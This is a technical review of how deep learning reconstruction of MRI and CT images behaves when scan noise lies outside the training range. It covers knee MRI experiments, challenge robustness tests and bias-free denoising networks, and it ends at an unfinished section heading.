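# Deep learning image reconstruction outside its training noise range: why it fails and how to check before clinical use

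## Image reconstruction, noise and the training range

Deep learning image reconstruction uses neural networks to compute medical images from a scanner's raw measurements. It allows shorter scans in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and lower X-ray doses in computed tomography (CT). These scans collect less or noisier information about the patient, and the network compensates using patterns it learned from earlier images. The technique is already routine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared two CT products, Canon's AiCE and GE Healthcare's TrueFidelity, in 2019.

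In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues at the FDA discuss the assumption, shared by all such products, that the data a network receives in the clinic come from a similar distribution to its training data. An input that breaks this assumption is out-of-distribution (OOD). Inputs can be OOD in several ways, but the concern here is noise. A scan may be noisier or cleaner than anything in the training data, or its noise may have a different texture.

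### From measurements to an image

Neither kind of scanner records a picture. An MRI scanner picks up radio signals from hydrogen nuclei, and these turn out to be samples of the image's Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each spatial frequency in the image, from broad shading to fine detail. The space of these samples is k-space. A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam gets through the body along many lines and from many angles. After a logarithm, each reading is the total attenuation along one line, and the full table of readings is the sinogram. One equation covers both machines:

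$$y = Ax + e$$

Here $x$ is the image, written as a list of $N$ pixel values, $y$ is the list of $m$ measurements and $e$ is the noise. The matrix $A$ is the forward model, the known map from an image to the measurements the scanner would record without noise. In MRI, $A$ multiplies the image by the sensitivity profile of each receiver coil, then takes the Fourier transform, and finally keeps only the frequencies that the scan sampled (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025, *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*). In CT, $A$ adds up the attenuation along each X-ray path. Reconstruction means recovering $x$ from $y$.

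Conventional methods reconstruct images well when there are plenty of measurements. An inverse Fourier transform is enough for a fully sampled MRI scan. For CT, filtered back projection filters the sinogram and then smears each reading back along the line on which it was measured. With too few measurements, many different images fit the same data. This can happen in accelerated MRI, where a scan with an acceleration factor of $R$ collects only one in $R$ of the k-space samples.

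For example, suppose a scanner measures only the sum of an image's two pixels. If the reading is 10, the image could be (5, 5), (9, 1) or (2, 8), because adding any multiple of (1, −1) changes the image but not the measurement. Such components, for which $Ax = 0$, make up the null space of $A$. In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) describe them as "invisible" to the imaging system and split every image into a measured part and a null part. They also define a wider, "generalized" null space, which includes components the scanner registers only very weakly. Recovering these means dividing by a very small number, which amplifies the noise along with the signal. How much of the image falls into this wider space depends on how much amplified noise is acceptable, so a noisier scan in effect leaves more of the image to be guessed.

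The guesswork needs prior knowledge of what images look like. The standard recipe is to look for the image that minimizes

$$\|y - Ax\|^2 + \lambda\,\Psi(x)$$

The first term is the squared distance from the data, which suits Gaussian noise. The second term, $\Psi$, penalizes implausible images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Before deep learning, people designed $\Psi$ by hand. Total variation, for instance, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours flat regions with sharp borders. Ayde, Vornehm and colleagues (2024), in *MRI at low field*, point out that the best value of $\lambda$ depends on the noise level in the measurements. Users of a conventional method can adjust $\lambda$, but many trained networks have no such parameter, and the equivalent setting is fixed in their weights during training.

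### Four kinds of learned reconstruction

The simplest design puts a denoising network after a conventional reconstruction. For CT, developers train the network on pairs of noisy and clean images of the same patient until its output from the noisy image is close to the clean one. The network works only on pixels, so it doesn't check its output against the sinogram.

An unrolled network uses the measurements several times during reconstruction. Each round applies a learned correction to the image, followed by the update $x \leftarrow x - \lambda A^{*}(Ax - y)$. The adjoint $A^{*}$ maps the difference between the predicted measurements $Ax$ and the actual measurements $y$ back to image space. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) treat this scheme as a classical optimization algorithm with a trained network in place of the hand-designed prior in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*.

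A direct map does not use $A$. AUTOMAP and iRadonMap map measurements straight to an image, so the network has to learn the scanner's physics as well as the appearance of the anatomy from examples. The review *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) attributes the difficulty of this to dimensionality. One fully connected layer from a 256 × 256 grid of samples to a 256 × 256 image needs about 4.3 billion weights.

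Developers can train a diffusion prior on good images alone, without measurements. They add Gaussian noise to the images in steps and train a network to remove it. Reconstruction starts from pure noise and alternates denoising steps with corrections towards $y$. Because $A$ is used only during reconstruction, one prior can serve many sampling patterns, though reconstruction is slow.

The noise in that training procedure is artificial and unrelated to any scanner's noise. Scanner noise enters through the correction step. In the simple single-coil version that Çukur and colleagues give, this step writes the measured samples back into the image unchanged, including their noise.

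Commercial products may not fit into just one of these categories. *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction* (Meier, Somasundaram and Brady, 2026) describes CT methods with networks that act on the projections, on the image or at several stages. The methods also differ in their training data and in the images they are trained to reproduce.

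### Where the noise comes from

Noise in MRI is mostly thermal and arises in the patient's body, the receiver coil and the preamplifier. In the raw data, the noise in the real and imaginary parts of each k-space sample follows a Gaussian distribution with zero mean. The inverse Fourier transform is linear, so the noise in the complex image is also Gaussian with zero mean. However, the image shown to the radiologist usually contains only the magnitude of each complex pixel, and taking the magnitude skews the noise distribution, making it Rician. The difference matters once the signal is less than about twice the noise.

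The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal strength divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For basic MRI sequences, Ayde and colleagues give the rule

$$\text{SNR} \propto \Delta x\,\Delta y\,\Delta z\,\sqrt{N_{\text{avg}}\,N_{\text{phase}}\,T_{\text{sampling}}}$$

where the first three factors are the sides of a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), $N_{\text{avg}}$ is the number of repeats that the scanner averages, $N_{\text{phase}}$ is the number of phase-encoding steps, roughly the lines of k-space it collects, and $T_{\text{sampling}}$ is the time it spends listening to each. Four repeats double the SNR. Halving the voxel on every side divides the SNR by eight, and with everything else equal it would take 64 repeats to buy that back, which no patient will lie still for.

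Field strength affects SNR even more. SNR grows as the field strength raised to a power between 1 and 7/4, depending on which noise source dominates, so a magnet ten times weaker reduces SNR by a factor of 10 to 56. Acceleration also reduces SNR, by a factor of at least $\sqrt{R}$. Parallel imaging, which uses several receiver coils to make up for the skipped samples, amplifies the noise further and unevenly across the image.

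The main source of noise in CT is the random arrival of X-ray photons. If a detector element expects 10,000 photons, the actual count will typically be off by the square root of that number, which is 100, or 1%. At a quarter of the dose, it expects 2,500 and the typical error is 50, or 2%. The logarithm turns relative errors in the counts into absolute errors in the line totals, and filtered back projection is linear, so the noise in the image doubles too. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2022) use the same rule in *Performance of a deep learning-based CT image denoising method*. Noise variance is inversely proportional to exposure, so a variance of $\sigma^2$ at full dose becomes $4\sigma^2$ at quarter dose. The standard deviation goes from $\sigma$ to $2\sigma$ and the SNR halves. In general, noise grows as one over the square root of the dose, but only roughly, because the detector's electronics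 add noise that does not shrink with the photon count.

CT noise also depends on the patient in a way that raw MRI noise does not. Rays that cross the pelvis from hip to hip lose far more photons than rays that cross it from front to back, so a single scan at one dose setting contains a range of noise levels.

### Fine grain and coarse grain

Two CT images can have the same noise standard deviation but look different, one fine-grained and the other blotchy. The noise power spectrum (NPS) describes this difference by showing how much noise power there is at each spatial frequency. To measure it, a physicist scans a uniform water phantom many times and subtracts the average image from each scan, so that only noise remains. The physicist then takes the Fourier transform of each noise image, squares its magnitude and averages the results. The total of the spectrum corresponds to the noise variance,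 and its shape corresponds to the texture.

*Perceptual thresholds for differences in CT noise texture* (Oostveen, Boedeker and colleagues, 2024) reports that the noise spectrum from one CT scanner peaked at 1.89 line pairs per centimetre with body settings and 4.64 with lung settings. A line pair is one light and one dark stripe, so a typical speck of noise, one stripe wide, is about 2.6 mm across in the body image and 1.1 mm in the lung image. Much of this difference comes from the reconstruction kernel, the filter used in filtered back projection. A sharp kernel keeps the high frequencies, which preserves both crisp edges and fine grain, while a smooth kernel suppresses both.

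People often summarize the spectrum with one number, either the peak frequency or the central frequency, which is the average frequency weighted by noise power. A lower value means coarser grain. Both numbers are useful but lose information. Observers in the study by Oostveen and colleagues could distinguish textures with the same peak or the same average frequency.

### The training noise range and how scans leave it

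A network's training noise range is the range of noise levels and textures in its training data. Developers largely choose this range. Zeng and colleagues trained one CT denoiser only on quarter-dose images and another on a mixture from 17% to 80% of full dose. By the square-root rule, noise in the mixture is about 1.1 to 2.4 times the full-dose level, so an ordinary full-dose scan of the same patient is slightly too clean to fall within the range. Genzel and colleagues instead drew fresh noise levels for their training data from a range that started at zero, so their networks had no gap at the clean end.

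Ordinary events in a radiology department can put a scan outside the training range, and they do not all affect the noise in the same way.

| Change in the scan | Amount of noise | Texture of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Large patient (CT) | Higher | Can change with the pixel size |
| Low dose (CT) | Higher | About the same after filtered back projection |
| Low field strength (MRI) | Higher | About the same, barring outside interference |
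| Faulty coil element (MRI) | Higher, mainly near the fault | Uneven across the image |
| Higher acceleration (MRI) | Higher | Often uneven across the image |
| New reconstruction kernel (CT) | Higher if sharper, lower if smoother | Changes |
| Thinner slices (CT) | Higher | About the same within a slice |

A 3 mm slice is roughly a running average of neighbouring 1 mm slices, as Zeng and colleagues explain, and this averaging lowers the noise without changing its grain within a slice. Patient size can change the grain in the network's input, because larger patients need a larger field of view. CT images usually have a fixed 512 × 512 grid, so a field of view of 340 mm gives pixels of 0.66 mm and one of 420 mm gives pixels of 0.82 mm. The network processes pixel values without using their physical size, so the same grain in millimetres becomes a different texture in its input.

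Some of these events change more than the noise. Higher acceleration increases the part of the image that the data do not determine, and a weaker magnet alters the contrast between tissues. A bad image from an accelerated scan is therefore poor evidence about the effect of noise alone.

A scan can also be less noisy than anything in the training set, for example because of extra averages, a small child scanned at an adult dose, or a stronger magnet. If every training image was noisy, training did not determine what the network does to a clean one, so such a scan is not safe by default.

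Discussions of robustness often confuse noise outside the training range with two other departures from the training conditions that have little to do with it. One is a change of anatomy, such as a head scan given to a network trained on abdomens, or a rare lesion. The other is a worst-case perturbation, where a researcher searches for the small $e$ that damages the output most, whereas scanner noise is random.

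When a scan falls outside the range, the mildest outcome is residual noise, which a radiologist can see and allow for. Oversmoothing is harder to spot because the network removes fine anatomy along with the noise, and the result looks clean. It can remove a small, faint lesion in the same way, leaving no visible gap. The network may also invent structure. Bhadra and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for false structure that comes from the prior and that the measurements could not have produced.

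A conventional reconstruction of bad data generally looks bad, which warns the radiologist. Delfino and colleagues worry that a learned reconstruction may not give this warning. Measuring the SNR of the finished image can't replace it. Learned methods tend to smooth too much, as Ayde and colleagues observe, and an image can have an excellent SNR even when smoothing has removed its detail.

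## Knee MRI networks tested at a different signal-to-noise ratio

Knee scans suit a test of noise because hospitals routinely take both a plain proton density-weighted scan and a fat-suppressed scan of the same view. Suppressing the bright signal from fat makes injuries easier to see but leaves much less signal overall. Knoll, Hammernik and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the generalization of learned image reconstruction*, collected both kinds on a single 3-tesla scanner, from 20 patients each. The noise level, measured in slices containing only background, was the same for both. The signal was about a quarter as strong with fat suppression, so the SNR was about 80 for the plain scans and 20 for the fat-suppressed ones.

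The two kinds of scan differ in contrast as well as SNR, so a network trained on one could fail on the other for either reason. To separate the effect of SNR from that of contrast, Knoll and colleagues made a third data set by adding Gaussian noise to the raw data of the plain scans until their SNR was also about 20.

### Mismatch in both directions

Knoll and colleagues tested a variational network, an unrolled design with ten rounds of 24 small learned filters each. They trained a separate copy on each data set, using 200 slices from ten patients and fourfold acceleration. They then tested the copies on the other ten patients of each sequence and compared the results with the fully sampled scans. Their main score was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

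| Training data | SSIM on a plain slice (SNR about 80) | SSIM on a fat-suppressed slice (SNR about 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, SNR 80 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Fat-suppressed, SNR 20 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Plain with added noise, SNR 20 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Half plain, half fat-suppressed | 0.94 | 0.89 |

These figures are for single slices, but the averages over the whole test set (378 plain and 365 fat-suppressed slices) follow the same pattern.

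The network trained at high SNR left a lot of noise in the fat-suppressed image. The network trained on fat-suppressed scans blurred the plain image slightly and left some aliasing, the fold-over ghosts that come from skipped k-space samples. In the third row, a network trained on plain scans with added noise behaved almost exactly like the one trained on fat-suppressed scans, which points to SNR as the cause. A more direct comparison used plain test scans with added noise. The network trained with matching contrast but a different SNR scored 0.74 on them, while the one trained with matching SNR but a different contrast scored 0.82.

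Knoll and colleagues relate this to the regularization weight $\lambda$, which this network learns from its training data. When trained at an SNR of 80, the network learns a weight that keeps the image close to the measurements, which lets noise through when the scan is noisier. Training at an SNR of 20 leads to stronger smoothing than a clean scan needs.

SSIM fell by 0.08 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, but the smaller drop doesn't make the second failure less dangerous, because blur is harder to spot than leftover noise.

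In the last row of the table, a network trained on five patients of each kind, with the same total of 200 slices, matched the specialized network for each kind. So one network can cover a range of SNR if its training data cover it too. Contrast still mattered a little. When Knoll and colleagues trained on a mix of plain scans with and without added noise, which covered both noise levels but only one contrast, SSIM on the fat-suppressed slice was 0.85.

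They also repeated the experiment with networks trained on 200 everyday photographs, converted into simulated k-space data, instead of knee data. The network trained on noise-free photographs scored only 0.65 on a fat-suppressed knee slice. Training on photographs with a random SNR between the two knee levels worked about as well as training on photographs matched to the test SNR, but all the photograph-trained networks left more aliasing than those trained on knees.

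These results come from one small network on one scanner, and Knoll and colleagues limit their claim about contrast and SNR to that set-up. In *Understanding domain shift in learned MRI reconstruction* (2022), He, Zimmer and colleagues looked at six other networks trained on knee or brain scans. They suggested that SNR, rather than anatomy, might explain why knee and brain scans responded differently to a change of training data. This is weaker support because they compared existing scans and did not vary the noise.

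### The challenge models with added noise

The 2019 fastMRI challenge was an open competition to reconstruct undersampled knee scans, and its test data came from the same source as its training data. In *Evaluation of the Robustness of Learned MR Image Reconstruction to Systematic Deviations*, Johnson, Jeong and colleagues (2021) therefore altered some of the test data and had the finalists rerun their models without retraining.

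For the noise test they took a fat-suppressed scan and measured the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the voxel intensities in a slice with no anatomy. They then added Gaussian noise to the k-space data, with a standard deviation of $0.5\sigma$ in one version and $\sigma$ in the other. According to Johnson and colleagues, this reduced the SNR to 2/3 and 1/2 of its original value. Those fractions would be right if standard deviations added up, but for independent noise it is the variances that add:

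$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (0.5\sigma)^2} \approx 1.12\,\sigma, \qquad \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} \approx 1.41\,\sigma$$

The SNR would then have fallen only to about 89% and 71% of the original, a much milder test than the fourfold gap in the earlier study. The noisier scans may well have stayed within the noise range of the challenge's training data.

Even so, Johnson and colleagues report that the finalists' reconstructions generally looked over-smoothed. Adaptive-CS-Network, an unrolled network from Philips and Leiden University Medical Center, was a partial exception, with images that looked less smooth but had a lower SSIM. The researchers don't say whether the extra texture was anatomy or leftover noise, and they don't single out any model for producing artefacts in response to the noise. During the competition, the developers of the Samoyed model had already trained it separately for each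 type of scan because the SNRs differed.

Oddly, noisier scans came out too smooth here, whereas a noisier scan came out noisy in the test by Knoll and colleagues. One plausible reason is that the challenge models were trained on scans of varied quality and could smooth a noisy input more strongly, while the variational network had learned a single setting at a single SNR. The two studies also differed in their training losses and the size of the mismatch, so they can't establish whether this explanation is right. Knowing that a scan is noisier than the training data is not enough to predict whether the image will be noisy or too smooth.

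In their review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) write that Johnson and colleagues found many of the models sensitive to distribution shifts. This summary groups together rather different results. Johnson and colleagues also changed the anatomy by drawing small shapes into the images, which the models blurred or erased. Reducing the number of receiver coils made little difference to most of the models.

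### Crossing training SNR with test SNR

In *Robust multi-coil MRI reconstruction via self-supervised denoising*, Aali, Arvinte and colleagues (2025) varied both SNRs over several levels for brain scans and fat-suppressed knee scans, which neither study above did. They scaled each scan by its signal intensity and defined SNR in decibels as $10\log_{10}(1/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise standard deviation after scaling, so a 10 dB drop multiplies the noise by about 3.2. The original brain scans averaged 32 dB, and they added noise to make versions at 22 and 12 dB. The knee scans started at 24 dB, and added noise lowered them to 14 and 4 dB.

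The main purpose of the study was to find out whether it helps to denoise the training images first. Usually nobody has noise-free scans to train a denoiser on. Aali and colleagues got around this with a form of Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates a denoiser's error from noisy data alone. In the simplest case, where $y$ is a clean image of $N$ pixels plus independent Gaussian noise and $g$ is the denoiser, the estimate is

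$$\|g(y) - y\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,g(y) - N\sigma^2$$

The first term is small when the output stays close to the noisy input. The divergence in the second term sums how strongly each output pixel responds to its own input pixel, so it penalizes a denoiser that copies noise. A denoiser that returned its input unchanged would have a first term of zero and a divergence of $N$, giving an estimated error of $N\sigma^2$, which is the noise it failed to remove. Training a denoiser to minimize this estimate requires only noisy images and a known noise level. Aali and colleagues used a generalized version that works with multi-coil data.

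They then trained two kinds of reconstruction network at each SNR, once on the noisy images and once on the denoised ones. One was a diffusion prior. The other was MoDL, an unrolled network with six rounds. The score here is the normalized root mean squared error (NRMSE), the size of the error divided by the size of the reference image, so lower is better and a completely black image would score 1. These are the averages over 100 brain examples at fourfold acceleration:

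| Network | Training images | Training SNR | Tested at 32 dB | Tested at 22 dB | Tested at 12 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion prior | Noisy | 32 dB | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.248 |
| Diffusion prior | Noisy | 22 dB | 0.085 | 0.145 | 0.262 |
| Diffusion prior | Noisy | 12 dB | 0.101 | 0.161 | 0.285 |
| Diffusion prior | Denoised | 32 dB | 0.080 | 0.138 | 0.249 |
| Diffusion prior | Denoised | 22 dB | 0.081 | 0.133 | 0.243 |
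| Diffusion prior | Denoised | 12 dB | 0.078 | 0.126 | 0.233 |
| Unrolled (MoDL) | Noisy | 32 dB | 0.082 | 0.141 | 0.384 |
| Unrolled (MoDL) | Noisy | 22 dB | 0.114 | 0.139 | 0.273 |
| Unrolled (MoDL) | Noisy | 12 dB | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.256 |
| Unrolled (MoDL) | Denoised | 32 dB | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.333 |
| Unrolled (MoDL) | Denoised | 22 dB | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.197 |
| Unrolled (MoDL) | Denoised | 12 dB | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.169 |

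The unrolled network, MoDL, gives its best result at each test SNR when trained at that SNR, with either kind of training image. Knoll and colleagues found the same dependence. MoDL learns its smoothing and its treatment of the measurements together, so training fits both to one noise level.

The diffusion prior depends much less on its training SNR, because the scan's own noise enters only during reconstruction. However, a prior trained on noisy images learns to reproduce the noise. When Aali and colleagues had such priors generate images from scratch, the images were noisy. Noisier training sets also gave worse reconstructions at every test SNR.

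With denoised training images the order reverses, and the prior from the noisiest scans has the lowest error in all three columns. This is hard to explain because the denoised images it was trained on were less accurate, with an average error of 0.115 at 12 dB against 0.065 at 32 dB, according to the supplement of the preprint version, *Robust multi-coil MRI reconstruction via self-supervised denoising* (2024). Aali and colleagues offer only the hypothesis that moderately imperfect images make the prior more robust and that a prior trained on cleaner images may overfit. The lower error may instead come from smoothing. Heavy denoising gives smoother training images, a prior trained on them would favour smoother reconstructions, and squared error tends to favour smooth images when the data leave fine detail uncertain. The SSIM figures partly fit this explanation, since at 32 dB the prior from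 the 12 dB scans had a slightly lower SSIM than the one from the 32 dB scans (0.951 against 0.954), despite its lower NRMSE.

The advantage was also less consistent in the knee. At the original 24 dB and fourfold acceleration, the prior trained on denoised 4 dB scans had an error of 0.166, slightly worse than the 0.162 for the prior trained on 24 dB scans. Its error was lower at 14 and 4 dB. Training on noisier scans after denoising them is therefore promising for one kind of network, but it isn't a general rule.

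The copy of MoDL trained on noisy knee images at 24 dB had an error of 1.202 on 4 dB scans, which is worse than a black image. The copy trained on denoised 4 dB images got worse as the scans got cleaner. At eightfold acceleration, its error was 0.322 on 4 dB scans, 0.372 at 14 dB and 0.436 at 24 dB.

### What one average hides

A train-by-test grid like this one separates the effect of a noisier scan from the effect of training at the wrong SNR, which a single score combines. Every network performs worse on a noisier scan because the scan contains less information. Networks in the same column are tested at the same SNR, so comparing them shows how much worse a network performs when it was trained at the wrong one.

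Averaging the error across test levels hides this drawback. In the brain table, the MoDL copies trained on noisy images at 32 dB and at 12 dB have nearly the same mean error over the three test levels, 0.202 and 0.210. But the 32 dB copy is excellent on clean scans and fails on noisy ones, while the 12 dB copy is mediocre at all three levels.

A realistic mix of patients makes the problem worse. Suppose nine in ten scans are at 32 dB and the tenth is at 12 dB. The MoDL copy trained on denoised 32 dB images has the lowest average error of the six, 0.108, so a hospital choosing by average error would choose it. Its error on the 12 dB scans is 0.333, about twice the 0.169 of the copy trained at 12 dB.

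*Scalable Unrolled Chains for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) includes pooled results for 7,135 knee slices. For one widely used unrolled network, the standard deviation of the normalized squared error across slices is larger than the mean (0.0429 against 0.0405), so the mean is a poor guide to the error for any particular patient. In a separate analysis of scans above an SNR threshold, the relative performance of the methods stayed stable as the threshold moved from 25 to 45 dB, so splitting by SNR doesn't always change a ranking.

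How two networks compare can depend on the noise in the test scans and on the score used. *Coarse-to-Fine 3D MRI Reconstruction via Resolution-Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) compares a new network with an established one on knee scans, after training both on data without added noise. When the test scans also had no added noise, the new network led by 2.23 dB in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score based on squared error. At a measurement SNR of 14 dB, its lead shrank to 0.79 dB, and the established network scored higher on the structural similarity index (SSIM), 0.862 to 0.841.

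Aali and colleagues point out that their reference images contain noise, which biases the comparison. When researchers make an accelerated scan by deleting samples from a full one, the remaining samples contain the same noise as the reference, so a network that leaves this noise in the image can score better than one that removes it.

These scores average over pixels, and a small lesion occupies few of them, so a reconstruction can score well without showing the lesion. Some challenge reconstructions that looked good and scored well had lost a meniscal tear (torn knee cartilage). The tear became much clearer when Johnson and colleagues used a different random sampling pattern at the same acceleration. They added no noise in that test, so it isn't evidence about the effect of noise. Aali and colleagues followed one torn meniscus as the test SNR fell from 24 to 12 dB, with diffusion priors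 trained at 14 dB. The image from the prior trained on denoised data deteriorated more gradually, but this was a single knee, and no radiologists rated the reconstructions.

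## Denoisers with and without bias terms

In the knee experiments, networks trained on clean scans left noise in noisy ones, and networks trained on noisy scans blurred clean ones. A made-up denoiser with a single weight makes both errors. Suppose each pixel value is $y = x + n$, where the true value $x$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$, and the noise $n$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. The denoiser multiplies $y$ by a weight $w$, and its mean squared error is

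$$(1-w)^2 s^2 + w^2\sigma^2$$

The first term is signal that the denoiser removes, and the second is noise that it lets through. Training at a noise level $\sigma$ gives the weight with the smallest total error, $w = s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$.

With $s^2 = 1$, training at $\sigma = 0.5$ gives $w = 0.8$. On cleaner data with $\sigma = 0.1$, this denoiser has an error of 0.0464, of which 0.04 is lost signal. The best possible weight would give an error of 0.0099. Leaving the data alone would give 0.01, so the denoiser makes the error almost five times as large.

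Training at $\sigma = 0.1$ instead gives $w \approx 0.99$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, this denoiser has an error of 0.245, compared with an optimum of 0.200. Almost all of this error is noise, because the denoiser barely changes its input.

A mismatch in either direction therefore makes the error larger than necessary. In this model the excess grows smoothly, though real networks can fail much more suddenly. With $w$ fixed at 0.8, the model's error is $0.04 + 0.64\sigma^2$, which approaches 0.04 as the data get cleaner. The denoiser removes 36% of the noise variance at every noise level.

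### The net bias

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, linked this sudden failure to the constants that networks add to their signals. Each layer of a typical denoising network computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias term, to each sum. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative results with zero. For any one input, each ReLU either passes its value on or blocks it. Once that pattern is known, only multiplications and additions remain, and the whole network reduces to

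$$f(y) = A_y\,y + b_y$$

Each row of the matrix $A_y$ contains the weights that produce one output pixel from all the input pixels. The net bias $b_y$ is everything the constants contribute to the output. Both depend on $y$, because a different input switches different ReLUs on and off.

Mohan and colleagues measured the net bias in DnCNN, a widely used 20-layer denoiser, on patches of photographs with added Gaussian noise. Noise levels are standard deviations on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. When they trained the network on all levels from 0 to 100, the net bias was small throughout. When they trained it only up to 55, or only up to 30, the net bias was small within the training range but grew extremely fast above it.

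Image quality fell at the same point. A denoiser subtracts $y - f(y) = (I - A_y)\,y - b_y$ from its input, which should be about as large as the noise. Above the training range it was much smaller, so a lot of noise stayed in the output. Three other network designs behaved the same way.

A toy example shows how a constant can do its job within the training range and fail outside it. Suppose part of a network sets values between −3 and 3 to zero, and moves larger values 3 units towards zero. Two ReLUs with bias terms of −3 are enough:

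$$\text{ReLU}(y-3) - \text{ReLU}(-y-3)$$

The threshold is stored in the weights and in effect encodes an assumed noise level. Where there is only noise, with $\sigma = 1$, about 99.7% of the values fall below the threshold in magnitude, and for these the output and the net bias are both zero. At $\sigma = 3$, about 32% of the values exceed the threshold. For each of them the net bias is −3 or 3, and the part of the noise beyond the threshold remains in the output.

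In a deep network, each layer's output determines which ReLUs switch on in the next, so such errors could build up. Training controls the sum of $A_y y$ and $b_y$ only at the noise levels in the training data. This is only a plausible account. Mohan and colleagues say their observations show that bias prevents networks from generalizing well, but do not fully explain why networks without bias terms generalize so well.

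### What removing the constants does

Without any additive constants, including those in the normalization layers, the net bias is zero and $f(y) = A_y y$. Multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ then multiplies every weighted sum by $\alpha$. It doesn't change any signs, so the same ReLUs stay on, and the factor passes through every layer:

$$f(\alpha y) = \alpha f(y) \quad \text{for } \alpha > 0$$

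This property is called scale homogeneity, or scale equivariance. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance*, show what it means for noise. If $n$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $\lambda$ is the noise level, then

$$f(x + \lambda n) = \lambda\, f\!\left(\frac{x}{\lambda} + n\right)$$

For example, if a network trained on noise only up to 50 is given an image with noise of 100, its output is the same as if it had denoised a half-contrast version of the image with noise of 50 and then doubled the result. The halved noise is within the training range, though the image's low contrast may be unfamiliar. Photographs contain many low-contrast areas, so the network can probably handle low contrast more easily than unfamiliar noise levels. However, the rescaling does not change the SNR and can't recover detail lost in the noise.

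A network without bias terms can't store a fixed threshold of 3. It has to compare each value with its surroundings, so its effective threshold rises with the noise. Mohan and colleagues saw this in the rows of $A_y$, where each output pixel became an average over a larger area as the noise increased, though the averaging still mostly did not cross edges.

They also found that the number of independent image components the network keeps is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma$, so it keeps about half as many when the noise doubles. The noise left in the output is $\sigma^2$ times the number of components, so the squared error grows in proportion to $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$.

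### Results across noise levels

Mohan and colleagues trained four network designs, each with and without bias terms, on 400 photographs and tested them on 68 others. In one example, they trained DnCNN only on noise levels up to 10 and tested it at 90. The version with bias terms performed poorly, while the version without them matched the best denoisers at that level.

They present their averages as curves, but *WINNet* (Huang and Dragotti, 2021) gives numbers for both versions of DnCNN after training on noise from 0 to 55. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), $20\log_{10}(255/\text{error})$, where the error is the root mean squared error per pixel. Higher is better, and halving the error adds 6 dB. The column for the noisy input follows directly from $\sigma$.

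| Noise level $\sigma$ | Noisy input (dB) | DnCNN with constants (dB) | DnCNN without constants (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2 | 37.75 | 37.73 |
| 25 | 20.2 | 29.15 | 29.11 |
| 45 | 15.1 | 26.62 | 26.58 |
| 65 | 11.9 | 23.00 | 25.12 |
| 85 | 9.5 | 16.07 | 24.10 |
| 105 | 7.7 | 13.19 | 23.33 |
| 145 | 4.9 | 10.79 | 22.18 |

As the noise level increases from 65 to 85, the typical pixel error of the ordinary network rises from about 18 to 40, while that of the network without constants rises from about 14 to 16. Within the training range, removing the constants worsens results on these photographs by at most 0.04 dB. The loss was 0.10 to 0.16 dB when Huang and Dragotti trained networks for a single noise level, and they attribute it to the network being less expressive.

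All these training ranges start at zero, so they can't show what happens when the input is cleaner than the training data. Huang and Dragotti also trained DnCNN only at a noise level of 25. Below that level, the ordinary version's PSNR hardly changed as the input got cleaner. The error of the one-weight denoiser levels off in the same way.

Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, found that SwinIR, a transformer-based denoiser, broke down at a noise level of 90 when trained at 10, and oversmoothed an image at 5 when trained at 25. Deleting the bias terms isn't enough to make a transformer scale-homogeneous, because some of its standard operations also break this property.

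Saied and Fleuret instead put a wrapper around the unmodified network. It subtracts the noisy image's mean, divides by its standard deviation, runs the network and then reverses both steps. This reduces the mismatch with the training noise but does not remove it. For example, if the clean image has a standard deviation of 50, noise with a standard deviation of 10 becomes 0.20 after the division, and noise of 90 becomes 0.87. The noise level after division never exceeds 1, however strong the original noise is.

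With the wrapper, SwinIR's performance changed much more smoothly above and below the training noise level. At matched noise levels, the wrapper reduced DnCNN's performance by at most 0.15 dB and improved it very slightly at a noise level of 50.

Adding a constant to every input pixel also adds that constant to every pixel of the wrapped network's output, since $f(ay + b) = af(y) + b$ for $a > 0$. This could matter in CT because, with scale homogeneity alone, the result may depend on where zero lies. The standard CT scale puts water at 0 and air at −1000.

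A more recent design still works at noise levels well above its training range. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, trained a network without bias terms on noise levels up to about 64. On 100 patches of photographs, its PSNR fell gradually from 28.9 dB at a noise level of 65 to 22.8 dB at 150 and 20.0 dB at 200.

These figures somewhat overstate the network's performance, because Markou clips the noisy input to the valid pixel range, which removes some of the noise before the network runs. On one set of test photographs, clipping added 2.23 dB at a noise level of 50, and the gain grew with the noise. Markou also tested only one trained network and didn't compare it with a version that had bias terms, so the result is consistent with the explanation by Mohan and colleagues but doesn't test it.

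Markou checked that the network was scale-homogeneous by comparing $f(\alpha y)$ with $\alpha f(y)$. The relative difference was below 0.0001. A single layer of the wrong type can raise it to about 0.9, so this check is worth running on the finished network even if its design is supposed to guarantee the property.

### Adjusting a network to the image at hand

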